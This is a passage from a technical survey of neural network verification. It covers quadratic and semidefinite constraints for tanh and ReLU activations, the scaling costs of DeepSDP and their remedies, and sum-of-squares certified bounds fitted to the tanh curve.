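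The single matrix M thus replaces a long list of inequalities. *Finite Step Performance of First-order Methods Using Interpolation Conditions Without Function Evaluations* (2020) notes that the number of shuffles grows like the factorial of the number of points. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 shuffles, but M has only 100 entries.

Like the earlier redundant inequalities, those from non-symmetric matrices strengthen the proof without shrinking the set of allowed points. Gyotoku and colleagues prove that if numbers x and y satisfy every sector bound and every pairwise constraint, then some function with slopes between 0 and 1 passes through all the points (xᵢ, yᵢ). Those points must then satisfy the rearrangement inequalities as well. But the S-procedure cannot derive the three-neuron inequality above from the sector and pairwise constraints. These constraints contribute a symmetric matrix T, which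 leaves the remainder (x − y)ᵀ(M − T)y. Changing the sign of x − y while keeping y fixed changes the sign of this remainder, so it can be nonnegative everywhere only if M = T, which is impossible because M is not symmetric.

### The completeness theorem

Willems and Brockett proved in *Some New Rearrangement Inequalities Having Application in Stability Analysis* (1968) that the matrix M must be doubly hyperdominant. Van Scoy and Lessard (2022) restate the result in *Absolute Stability via Lifting and Interpolation* for y = φ(x), where φ is increasing and φ(0) = 0. The inequality yᵀMx ≥ 0 holds for all such functions and all inputs if and only if M is doubly hyperdominant. The theorem also applies to functions with slopes between 0 and 1 if x − y replaces x as the input, because y also increases with x − y.

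Functions that are close to steps show why the conditions on M are necessary. Suppose M₁₂ is positive and the activation is a nondecreasing function that is 0 for all inputs up to 0 and reaches 1 at a small input ε > 0. If neuron 1 receives the input ε, neuron 2 receives −1 and every other neuron receives 0, then yᵀMx = εM₁₁ − M₁₂, which is negative for small enough ε. Similar choices rule out negative row and column sums.

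The theorem originally concerned one function in a feedback loop, with x₁, x₂ and so on as its inputs at different times. The same algebra applies when they are the inputs of different neurons at one time. Megretski, D'Amato and colleagues (2001), in *New results for analysis of systems with repeated nonlinearities*, gave constraints for several copies of an increasing or slope-restricted function, and Kulkarni and Safonov extended the completeness result to such copies. (Constraints can also couple different neurons at different times, which matters for signals.)

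Van Scoy and Lessard explain completeness through interpolation. They start from the conditions under which some function in the class passes through a given set of points. The valid inequalities are those that hold for every set of points meeting these conditions, and they form the dual of the interpolation set. This gives a systematic way to find all the inequalities of a chosen form for other classes of functions.

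The theorem establishes completeness only for inequalities in which each term multiplies an output by an input, which leaves out value bounds because they contain constants. More importantly, it covers only inequalities that hold for every function in the class, and tanh is just one of those functions. For example, suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and 2 and outputs 0.1 and 1. These values satisfy the sector bounds, the value bounds and both pairwise constraints, but tanh gives 0.762 and 0.964. The ratio tanh(x)/x falls as x grows, while the ratio of output to input in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.5. No doubly dominant matrix can exclude the example, since some odd function with slopes between 0 and 1 produces those outputs.

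Gyotoku and colleagues study a linear system in a feedback loop with several copies of one function, and ask whether its state always returns to zero. When the semidefinite program finds no proof, a related program, called its dual, has a solution. If that solution is a matrix of rank one, they can use it to find a function in the class for which the state does not always return to zero. This function is a counterexample, so no choice of M could have produced a proof for the whole class.

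Their first example has four copies and does not assume oddness. The function they find gives 0.011 at input 0.799, where tanh gives 0.663. It also gives −0.091 at −0.128 and 0 at 0.418. An increasing odd function that gives −0.091 at −0.128 must give 0.091 at 0.128 and at least as much at 0.418, so adding the odd constraints excludes this function. Their second example assumes oddness, and the function they find levels off at 0.112. It still has that value at input 0.988, where tanh gives 0.757. Whether the same loop would be stable with tanh remains open. *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to discrete-time systems.

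### Products of value bounds

Value bounds can link neurons too, if the verifier multiplies them together. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, both 1 − yᵢ and 1 + yⱼ are positive, and so is their product:

(1 − yᵢ)(1 + yⱼ) ≥ 0.

The same holds for (1 − yᵢ)(1 − yⱼ) and (1 + yᵢ)(1 + yⱼ). When i = j, the product (1 − yᵢ)(1 + yⱼ) gives the value bound. These inequalities don't require oddness or a repeated function, so the two neurons can have different functions as long as both are bounded by −1 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues describe how to do this for any set defined by linear inequalities: multiply any two of them and give the product a nonnegative weight.

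The products exclude no points that the value bounds allow, but the S-procedure cannot derive them by adding value bounds. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂), which is never negative. From 1 − y₁² ≥ 0 and 1 − y₂² ≥ 0 alone, the best it can prove is −½, with the certificate

(1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) + ½ = ½(1 − y₁²) + ½(1 − y₂²) + ½(y₁ + y₂ − 1)².

Adding the product as a constraint raises the bound to 0. A network with n neurons has 2n linear bounds on its outputs and n(2n − 1) products of two different bounds. For 100 neurons, that is 19,900 products, so a verifier may have to use only some of them to keep the computation manageable.

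### The complete set for repeated ReLU

For ReLU, a complete set of quadratic constraints exists for the function itself, which is a much stronger result than completeness for a class of functions. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, by Vahedi Noori, Hu, Dullerud and Seiler, characterises every quadratic inequality without linear or constant terms that the inputs and outputs of n ReLU neurons satisfy.

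The proof has one case for each pattern of input signs. Within a case, each output is either 0 or equal to its input, so the quadratic expression in x and y becomes a quadratic expression vᵀAv in the absolute values vᵢ = |xᵢ|, which can be any nonnegative numbers. The inequality is valid for that sign pattern exactly when A is copositive, meaning that vᵀAv ≥ 0 for every vector v with no negative entries. There are 2ⁿ sign patterns, so the full test consists of 2ⁿ copositivity conditions.

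One example is the inequality y₁y₂ ≥ 0 for two neurons. If both inputs are positive, y₁y₂ equals v₁v₂, whose matrix is copositive even though it has a negative eigenvalue. For the other three sign patterns, y₁y₂ is zero. All four conditions hold, so the inequality is valid.

Only ReLU and its flipped version, −max(0, −x), each applied to every entry, satisfy every inequality in the complete set. Any quadratic inequality without linear terms that holds for one also holds for the other, because changing the signs of x and y together leaves the quadratic expression unchanged.

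Checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues use a simpler sufficient condition. They require the matrix to be the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and one with no negative entries. Every copositive matrix up to 4 × 4 meets this condition, but some larger ones do not. The method still has 2ⁿ conditions, which restricts it to small n. In a feedback loop with four ReLU neurons, the complete set of constraints proved stability up to a gain of about 1.10, while a smaller set of standard ReLU constraints proved it only up to just below 0.70.

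That smaller set already makes the doubly hyperdominant matrices unnecessary for ReLU. Since yⱼ ≥ 0, xᵢ ≤ yᵢ and (xᵢ − yᵢ)yᵢ = 0 for ReLU, every term of (x − y)ᵀMy is nonnegative if M has no positive off-diagonal entries, whatever the row and column sums are. For tanh, both yⱼ and xᵢ − yᵢ can have either sign, so the terms can be negative, and the conditions on the row and column sums are needed.

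Part of the ReLU approach carries over to tanh. If IBP shows that some pre-activations are never negative, then y and x − y are nonnegative for those neurons. A verifier can multiply any two of these quantities to get a valid inequality, and more generally, any copositive matrix gives one. For neurons whose pre-activations are never positive, the verifier can first flip the signs of x and y.

The argument by cases also extends to the class of all functions with φ(0) = 0 and slopes between 0 and 1. Each case now fixes the order of the n inputs and zero on the number line, instead of the signs. The gaps between neighbouring values of y, and between neighbouring values of x − y, can then be any nonnegative numbers. Each order gives one copositivity condition, and a quadratic inequality without linear or constant terms is valid for the whole class exactly when all these conditions hold. There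 are (n + 1)! orders, so four neurons require 120 conditions, compared with 16 for ReLU.

The proof does not extend to tanh because it relies on two properties of ReLU that tanh lacks: the graph consists of two straight pieces, and multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that describing functions other than ReLU more tightly requires treating each one separately and using more of its structure.

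## How is a whole network verified, and how does the cost grow?

A verifier can put the constraints on every neuron of a network into one semidefinite program, as Fazlyab and colleagues do in DeepSDP. A single matrix covers all the layers, so the proof can use how neurons in different layers vary together. In the original experiments, this gave far tighter bounds than linear programming. But the matrix has a row for every neuron, and the solver's time and memory grow much faster than the network. Researchers have found several ways to reduce both, but have tested most of them only on ReLU networks.

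### One matrix inequality for all the layers

The first step is to stack the input, the outputs of all L hidden layers and the number one in a single vector,

z = (x⁰, x¹, …, xᴸ, 1).

Every other quantity in the network is a linear function of z. The pre-activations of layer k + 1 are Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ, and the network's output is Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ. A quadratic inequality about any of these quantities is therefore an inequality about zᵀMz for some symmetric matrix M. DeepSDP has three such matrices:

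- The input matrix M_in satisfies zᵀM_in z ≥ 0 for every allowed input. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then zᵀM_in z is a weighted sum of the products (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ), with one multiplier per input.
- The activation matrix M_mid satisfies zᵀM_mid z ≥ 0 for every z that the network can produce. It is a weighted sum of sector bounds, value bounds and any other constraints on the neurons.
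- The output matrix M_out expresses the property in question with the opposite sign, so the output is acceptable when zᵀM_out z ≤ 0.

The solver looks for nonnegative multipliers that make M_in + M_mid + M_out negative semidefinite, meaning that the sum has no positive eigenvalues. If it finds them, every allowed input gives an acceptable output. To prove this, let z be the vector that the real network produces for an allowed input. Then zᵀM_in z, zᵀM_mid z and zᵀM_out z add up to at most zero. The first two are nonnegative, so the third is at most zero, which means the output is acceptable. This is the S-procedure again, with the signs reversed.

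As an example, take two tanh neurons in a row, f(x) = tanh(tanh(x)), with x between −1 and 1. The vector is z = (x⁰, x¹, x², 1), and the claim is f(x) ≤ 1. With suitable multipliers, the three terms are

- input: 1 − (x⁰)²
- activations: 2x¹(x⁰ − x¹) + 2x²(x¹ − x²)
- output: 2x² − 2

and the sum of the three matrices is

```
-1   1   0   0
 1  -2   1   0
 0   1  -2   1
 0   0   1  -1
```

Its eigenvalues are 0, −0.586, −2 and −3.414, so the claim holds. The true maximum is 0.642. As in the one-neuron example, these constraints cannot prove a bound below 1. A tighter bound needs more constraints in M_mid, such as local or offset sectors, but the rest of the procedure stays the same.

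### Half-spaces, polytopes and ellipsoids

The verifier can also search for the best bound on a weighted sum of the outputs, cᵀf(x) ≤ d, by treating d as another unknown and minimising it. The result is a half-space that contains every output. Repeating this for several directions c gives a polytope and requires one semidefinite program per face. Proving robustness for a ten-class classifier takes nine inequalities, one for each incorrect class, and each inequality needs its own program with its own multipliers.

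Bounding the outputs with an ellipsoid takes one program. Fazlyab and colleagues describe the ellipsoid as the set of outputs y with ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1, and choose A and b to minimise its volume. M_out contains products of these unknowns, so the matrix inequality is no longer linear in them, but a standard rewriting (the Schur complement) gives an equivalent convex program.

M_out can involve the input as well as the output. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022) use this in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* to bound a network's gain, which is the smallest κ for which ‖f(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖ on the input set. A method that only computes an output range for each neuron cannot express this property directly.

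Fazlyab and colleagues also used polytopes to check a controller. They trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to imitate a control law that takes more computation, for a system with two state variables. If every state in a box leads to a next state in the same box, a system that starts there never leaves. To check this, they computed a polytope containing all the next states and tested whether it fit inside the box. The largest box that passed allowed each variable to range from −0.65 to 0.65, while the system's own limits were −5 and 5.

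### The original experiments

DeepSDP's theory covers tanh and the sigmoid, but all the original experiments used ReLU. In the main comparison, the networks had ten inputs, one output and random weights, and each input could range from 0.8 to 1.2. The table below gives the average upper bound on the output over 100 networks of each depth. The exact values come from mixed-integer programming, which searches through the combinations of ReLU pieces. The earlier SDP is a relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published in 2018.

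| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Earlier SDP | Linear program | DeepSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 | 165 s |

With two hidden layers, DeepSDP's bound is 24% above the exact value, while the linear program's is almost four times the exact value. The linear program takes negligible time, but with five layers its bound is nearly 14 times DeepSDP's. The exact method took 0.04 seconds with one layer and 26 seconds with two. There are no exact values for deeper networks, so it is unclear how much of the 218.8 bound is conservatism and how much is real growth in the output.

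The relaxation can leave a small gap even for one layer. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which DeepSDP is exact for a single ReLU neuron and for some networks with one hidden layer, for example when the inputs form a box and the weight matrix is diagonal. ReLU has an exact quadratic description, so the gap in the other cases comes from the S-procedure.

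These numbers are a poor guide to tanh networks, because a ReLU network's output can grow with every layer, and so can the bound. The output of a tanh network with one output is at most the sum of the absolute weights in its last layer plus the absolute bias, whatever the depth. Any verifier that includes the value bounds can prove this limit, so its bound cannot grow with depth as the bounds in the table do. For tanh, it is more relevant how far below that limit the bound falls.

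### What pairwise constraints added

Fazlyab and colleagues also tested the constraints that link two neurons with the same activation function, using random ReLU networks with ten neurons per layer. These constraints tightened the polytopes around the outputs, especially for deep networks. The improvement came from pairs in different layers, and they saw no loss of accuracy when they left out pairs within a layer. Most of the remaining pairs were also redundant, but the team had no way to tell in advance which ones would help.

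The result for pairs within a layer may not carry over to tanh. In the earlier example, tanh(x + 0.1) − tanh(x), both neurons are in the same layer, and the pairwise constraint greatly improved the bound.

When two neurons share an activation function, the pairwise constraint between them follows directly from the slope restriction, so DeepSDP's use of it is sound. The matrix of multipliers must be diagonal when the neurons may have different functions and each function is known only to lie in the sector. Xue and colleagues write in a footnote that only a diagonal matrix is valid, but this is too strict, because it would also rule out pairwise constraints between neurons that share a function.

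### Counting the cost

An interior-point solver, the standard kind for semidefinite programs, starts inside the set of allowed solutions and moves towards the best one in steps. At each step it solves a system of linear equations with one equation per multiplier. With p multipliers, storing the system takes about p² numbers and solving it takes about p³ operations. The following table applies these estimates to a network of 384 neurons, leaving out the few multipliers for the input set.

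| Constraints | Multipliers | Memory for the system | Arithmetic per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| two per neuron | 768 | 5 MB | 1 |
| nine per neuron | 3,456 | 96 MB | 91 |
| two per neuron, and every pair once | 74,304 | 44 GB | about 900,000 |
| two per neuron, and every pair twice | 147,840 | 175 GB | about 7 million |

Two multipliers per neuron are enough for a sector bound and a value bound, and nine allow several offset sectors. Coupling every pair of neurons once adds 73,536 multipliers. Tanh networks can couple each pair twice, because tanh is an odd function and therefore satisfies a second constraint with plus signs in place of minus signs. Including the products of value bounds would add another 294,528 multipliers.

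The cost also depends on the size of the matrix, which for this network is 395 × 395 with ten inputs and 1,169 × 1,169 with the 784 pixels of a small image. Preparing the linear system can take up to about p²N² + pN³ further operations, where N is the number of rows. When the number of multipliers is proportional to the number of neurons n, each step takes at most on the order of n⁴ operations in total, and fewer if the solver exploits the simple form of each constraint. When the number of unknowns grows like n², the total per step is of order n⁶.

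This explains why published estimates differ so much. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) estimate that interior-point methods take time that grows as n⁶ and memory that grows as n⁴, or about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) says more recent solvers take roughly cubic time, but still concludes that they are too slow for medium-sized networks.

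Whether a program runs at all can also depend on how it is passed to the solver. Xue and colleagues found that DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on a server with 692 gigabytes, for a network of 480 neurons and a matrix with 484 rows. DeepSDP often ran more than ten times faster when a software package first converted the program into its dual, an equivalent program in which unknowns and constraints exchange roles. The speed-up surprised them, and they suspected the solver's internal heuristics. The number of equations probably explains it. If the solver treats each of the 117,370 distinct entries of the matrix as a separate equation, its linear system alone takes up 110 gigabytes. The dual form has one equation per multiplier.

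### Fewer pairs and smaller matrices

The simplest way to reduce the number of multipliers is to leave out most of the neuron pairs. If the 384 neurons form six layers of 64, coupling only neurons in the same layer takes 12,096 multipliers, and coupling neighbouring layers as well takes 32,576. Dividing each layer into blocks of eight and coupling neurons only within a block takes 1,344. The proof loses whatever the omitted pairs would have contributed, and in the ReLU experiments the useful pairs were the ones between layers.

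A second saving comes from zeros in the matrix. In the example with two tanh neurons, the entry that links x⁰ to x² is zero, because each constraint involves only a neuron's own input and output. The 4 × 4 matrix is a sum of three copies of

```
-1   1
 1  -1
```

placed on the pairs (x⁰, x¹), (x¹, x²) and (x², 1). Each copy is negative semidefinite, so the sum is too, and the solver never has to examine the whole matrix at once.

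The solver can replace one large matrix inequality with several small ones, without losing accuracy, if the matrix's pattern of nonzero entries is chordal. The pattern defines a graph with one point for each row and a line between two points if the entry that links them can be nonzero. The pattern is chordal if every loop of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours on the loop. This works because a matrix with a chordal pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal group of points that are all joined to one another.

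Xue and colleagues prove that DeepSDP can always be split in this way if each activation constraint stays within one layer. A layer's outputs then share nonzero matrix entries only with the layers next to it and with the constant 1. A property such as a gain bound also links the input to the last layer, which creates a loop with no links across it. Xue and colleagues restore the split by treating the last layer as if it were linked to every other layer. Each small matrix then covers two neighbouring layers, the last layer and the constant 1.

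Splitting the matrix into blocks helps most when the network is deep. For six layers of 64 neurons with ten inputs, the largest block has 193 rows, compared with 395 for the full matrix. If the computation for each block grows with the cube of its size, splitting only halves the total for this network, but reduces it more than a hundredfold for 60 layers of 64 neurons. Individual layers are not split, so a shallow, wide network gains little.

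Xue and colleagues tested ReLU networks that predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, applying the same network repeatedly to look further ahead. With a second round of splitting, they computed bounds 30 steps ahead, which amounts to 120 hidden layers of 40 neurons each. They prove that any solution after the second split is also valid for the original program. They observed no loss of accuracy from the second split and conjecture that there never is one. On shallower networks, the unsplit program in its dual form was faster. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) points out that if the weight matrices contain many zeros, those also carry over to the program.

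The pairwise constraints that helped DeepSDP most can reduce the benefit of splitting. Constraints between neurons in the same layer fit inside the existing blocks. Constraints between neurons in neighbouring layers need larger blocks because they involve a third layer, the one that feeds the first neuron's pre-activation. Constraints between neurons in more distant layers fill in the zeros that splitting relies on. Newton and Papachristodoulou drop pairwise constraints entirely for this reason, and because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

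### Layer-by-layer programs with extra cuts

Adding linear inequalities can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, Lan, Lomuscio and Zheng (2022) write the relaxation layer by layer and strengthen it with linear cuts, which are inequalities that the real network always satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. They construct the cuts by multiplying known linear inequalities together and then replacing each product of variables with a single new variable.

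Adding every cut at once would make the program too large, so the algorithm adds them in rounds. On networks for recognising handwritten digits, the share of cases certified rose from 35% to 70% at about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% at about 10,000. However, the program has more constraints and has to be solved repeatedly.

### First-order solvers

Dathathri and colleagues keep the relaxation and change the solver. Their method never stores the matrix, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of activations.

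It relies on the fact that imperfect multipliers still give a valid bound. First rescale all the inputs and activations so that they lie between −1 and 1. For any nonnegative multipliers, adding the weighted constraints to the quantity of interest gives an upper bound of the form c + ½zᵀMz, where c and M depend on the multipliers. No entry of z is larger than 1 in absolute value, so zᵀz is at most the number of entries, m. If μ is the largest eigenvalue of M, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative, the quantity is at most

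c + ½mμ.

For the two tanh neurons above, m is 4. With all the multipliers at zero, μ is 1 and the formula gives f(x) ≤ 2. With both sector multipliers at 1, μ drops to 0.618 and the bound to 1.236. The best bound from these constraints is still 1, but each intermediate result is valid, so the solver can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. (The full method has additional multipliers, which it needs to reach 1 here.)

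At each step, the solver estimates the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue and uses it to adjust the multipliers. The estimate requires only matrix-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network, so the method runs well on graphics processors. An exact eigenvalue computation at the end keeps the final bound from depending on the estimate. For a large convolutional network, this exact computation took five minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for an estimate.

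The table shows the percentage of test images for which Dathathri and colleagues proved that no allowed perturbation changes a correct label. The last column shows the percentage that survived an actual attack, which is an upper limit on the percentage that can be verified. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs.

| Network | Linear program | First-order SDP | Survived attack |
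|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 10,000 activations | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 activations | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, about 20,000 activations | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

Each image took up to three hours on one graphics processor. On small networks, inexact optimisation gave bounds only slightly worse than those from an interior-point solver. The gap between the bound and the attack result was much wider for the largest network, and in preliminary tests it kept growing with network size, so a program that fits in memory may still not give a useful bound.

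The same solver can prove quadratic properties. Dathathri and colleagues applied it to a network that generates images of digits from a short code, and bounded the squared distance between the original image and the generated one when the code changes slightly. The solver could handle changes in the code about 50 times as large as IBP could.

Other recent methods derive a fast bound from a semidefinite program instead of solving it. *SDP-CROWN* builds such a bound into linear bound propagation. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) starts from a semidefinite relaxation of a ReLU layer and replaces its matrix condition with a simpler one based on diagonal dominance. Both derivations use the special form of ReLU.

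### When the program loses its interior

Deep networks can also cause numerical problems. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) traced these problems to the shape of the feasible set. In DeepSDP's dual, the unknown is a matrix P that stands for zzᵀ, the matrix of all products of two entries of z. An actual run of the network gives a P of rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition and requires only that P satisfies the constraints and has no negative eigenvalues.

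Interior-point solvers work reliably if some allowed P has only positive eigenvalues. Without such a P, the two programs may have different optimal values, or the best multipliers may not exist. The earlier pairwise constraint for two neurons with equal pre-activations is an example of the second problem, because no finite multiplier is enough to prove that their outputs are equal.

In a ReLU network, a single neuron that always outputs zero removes the interior if its computed upper bound is also zero. The corresponding diagonal entry of P must then be zero, so P has a zero eigenvalue. Small weights can have nearly the same effect because they force a diagonal entry close to zero.

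To measure how much room is left, Ueda and colleagues computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of P can take. For networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on tiny versions of the MNIST images, this value averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten or more layers, it was zero up to numerical error, even in 512-bit arithmetic.

They then tried five changes to the program on full-size MNIST images, with an ordinary solver. Two helped substantially. One allows a small error in the ReLU equation y(y − x) = 0, and the other removes the lower and upper bounds on the hidden neurons. The table shows the percentage of programs that the solver completed, where "Standard SDP" is the 2018 relaxation.

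| Layers | Standard SDP | Layer-by-layer SDP | Error of 0.01 allowed | Hidden bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

Allowing an error made the bounds noticeably looser, while removing the hidden bounds had little effect. Ueda and colleagues conclude that using hidden bounds is a habit inherited from linear programming and does more harm than good. Other experiments suggest that hidden bounds can help. Dathathri and colleagues almost closed the gap to the attack on three small networks by starting from tighter hidden bounds, and Xue and colleagues could not obtain any bound on their network's gain from sector constraints alone. The value of hidden bounds seems to depend on the other constraints and on the depth.

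Ueda and colleagues expect a missing interior to cause even more trouble for first-order solvers. It could slow them down or leave them with a loose bound, but it would not invalidate the bound of Dathathri and colleagues, which holds for any nonnegative multipliers.

### Which remedies carry over to tanh?

Newton and Papachristodoulou tested chordal splitting within a polynomial optimisation method on sigmoid and tanh networks with random weights, including a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons. The experiments with first-order solvers, linear cuts and repairs for a missing interior used only ReLU networks.

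Chordal splitting should carry over to tanh without loss, because it depends on which variables appear together and not on the activation function. The first-order solver needs only quadratic constraints and bounds on the activations, and both are available for tanh. The cuts need new inequalities, since those of Lan and colleagues are for ReLU.

Removing the hidden bounds is harder to justify for tanh than for ReLU. ReLU has an exact quadratic description without them, but the local sectors that make tanh constraints tight are valid only on a known interval. Keeping the bounds can also cause numerical problems. If a tanh neuron's pre-activation lies between 4 and 5, its output lies between 0.99933 and 0.99991. The bound on this output forces the smallest eigenvalue of P below about 4 × 10⁻⁸, even though the neuron is far from inactive. Shifting and rescaling each output to [−1, 1], as Dathathri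 and colleagues do, removes this particular cause.

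## How tight are constraints fitted to the tanh curve, and do they beat linear bounds?

Quadratic inequalities fitted to the tanh curve follow it much more closely than the sector and value bounds. In a benchmark from May 2026, Khalife and colleagues compared the fitted inequalities with optimised linear bounds on random tanh networks. The fitted inequalities gave tighter results on wide networks, but on narrow ones the linear bounds were tighter on average. On the largest networks, the fitted inequalities took about 17 times as long.

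### Curved boundaries

A sector has straight edges, because its inequality is a product of two linear factors. A general quadratic inequality can have a curved edge. For example, every point of the tanh curve satisfies

(1 + y)(x − y) + 0.061 ≥ 0.

The smallest value of (1 + y)(x − y) on the curve is about −0.06099, near x = −1.22, so 0.061 is just enough. The edge is a hyperbola that stays close to the curve for all negative inputs:

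| x | tanh(x) | Upper limit from the sector bound | Upper limit from the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.995 | 0 | −0.970 |
| −2 | −0.964 | 0 | −0.942 |
| −1 | −0.762 | 0 | −0.753 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.058 |

For x ≤ 0, the hyperbola is at most 0.07 above the curve. Since tanh is odd, replacing (x, y) with (−x, −y) gives a second inequality, which bounds the curve from below for positive inputs. Lower bounds for negative inputs need other inequalities.

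### Fitting the inequalities

Khalife and colleagues find such inequalities numerically. They choose a short piece of the curve and look for the six coefficients of

q(x, y) = c₁x² + c₂y² + c₃xy + c₄x + c₅y + c₆.

The fit uses points sampled on the chosen piece and along the whole curve, plus points off the curve. Its target is for q to be at least 0.01 at every sample on the curve and at most −0.01 at every point off it. The points off the curve keep q from being positive everywhere, which would make the inequality useless. Their positions also determine whether the edge of the region follows the curve from above or from below.

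Some of these requirements may conflict, so the fit allows violations but penalizes them. For tanh, the penalty per unit of violation is 10 for samples on the chosen piece and for points off the curve, and 1 for samples along the whole curve. A small penalty on the squared coefficients keeps them from growing. The result is a convex quadratic program with the same form as a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points.

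Khalife and colleagues fitted tanh for inputs from −20 to 20, using 5,000 samples across that range. They used the intervals [−4, −1.5] and [−2, 0] for upper bounds, and [−2, −0.7] and [−1.2, −0.5] for lower bounds. These four fits and their mirror images gave eight inequalities, and the value bound, 1 − y² ≥ 0, is the ninth.

### Proving that they hold

An inequality fitted to sampled points may fail between them. With 0.060 in place of 0.061, for example, the hyperbola would cross the curve and the inequality would fail, but only for x between about −1.35 and −1.11, so a sample with no points in that interval would miss the error. Khalife and colleagues therefore prove each inequality with a sum-of-squares certificate.

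A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative. To look for such a sum, write the polynomial as vᵀQv, where v is a list of monomials (products of powers of the variables), and search for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. For example, with v = (x², y),

x⁴ − 2x²y + 2y² = vᵀQv, where Q = [1, −1; −1, 2],

and the sum of squares is (x² − y)² + y². The search is a semidefinite program. It can fail even when the polynomial is never negative, and Newton and Papachristodoulou mention the Motzkin polynomial as a well-known example.

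Tanh is not a polynomial, so Khalife and colleagues replace it with polynomials that have known error bounds. They divide [−20, 20] at 0, ±1, ±2.5, ±4 and ±6. On the two outer intervals, they approximate tanh by a constant. On each of the eight inner intervals, they use a degree-seven polynomial p(x) that equals tanh at selected points, and they use the interpolation error formula to find an ε such that |tanh(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε. The curve therefore lies inside a thin band around p, so if q ≥ 0 throughout the band, then q ≥ 0 on the curve.

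The hyperbola provides a simple example on the interval [−20, −6], where tanh is within ε = 0.00002 of −1. With w = y + 1, the certificate is

(1 + y)(x − y) + 0.061 = 10,001(ε² − w²) + (361 − (x + 1)²)/40,000 + (100w + (x + 1)/200)² + r,

where r is about 0.052. The first term is nonnegative because |w| ≤ ε, and the second because x is at least −20. The third is a square.

This certificate needs only constant multipliers, as in the S-procedure. On the inner intervals, the constraints describing the band contain powers of x up to the seventh, and the multipliers can be sums of squares. If the band is described by g₁ ≥ 0, g₂ ≥ 0, …, the solver searches for sums of squares σ₁, σ₂, … such that q − σ₁g₁ − σ₂g₂ − … is also a sum of squares. These programs are small because they have only two variables. For example, writing a polynomial of degree eight in x and y as a sum of squares takes a basis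 of 15 monomials.

An inequality enters the list only if it passes on every interval. Khalife and colleagues also checked the list with Frama-C, a tool for verifying C programs, and two solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic. The inequalities need proving only once. A verifier can then use all nine for any neuron whose pre-activation stays between −20 and 20, and IBP is enough to check this.

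### Two lines per neuron

Linear verifiers enclose each neuron's curve between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the usual construction for functions that change from convex to concave. Tanh is concave for positive inputs, so on a positive interval the chord between the endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. On [1, 3], the chord and the tangent at x = 2 give

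0.762 + 0.117(x − 1) ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.964 + 0.071(x − 2).

On a negative interval, the chord is the upper bound and the tangent is the lower bound. If the interval contains zero, the verifier generally uses tangents for both bounds.

The two lines on [1, 3] enclose an area of 0.17, the same as the offset local sector with its tip at x = 2. Two such lines also give a quadratic constraint. If A(x) is the lower line and B(x) the upper one, then (y − A(x))(B(x) − y) ≥ 0 holds on the interval, so a semidefinite program can also use the bounds from a linear verifier.

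The verifier combines the lines by working backwards from the output. To find a lower bound, it starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. The result is linear in the pre-activations, and therefore in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating this for every layer leaves a linear function of the network's input, and its minimum over a box is at a corner. Li and colleagues compare this to computing a gradient. Unlike IBP, this procedure lets terms from different neurons cancel before it takes the minimum.

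### Which lines are best?

The lines that fit the curve most closely can give a worse bound on the network. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example with two sigmoid neurons. It simplifies to

f = 7σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

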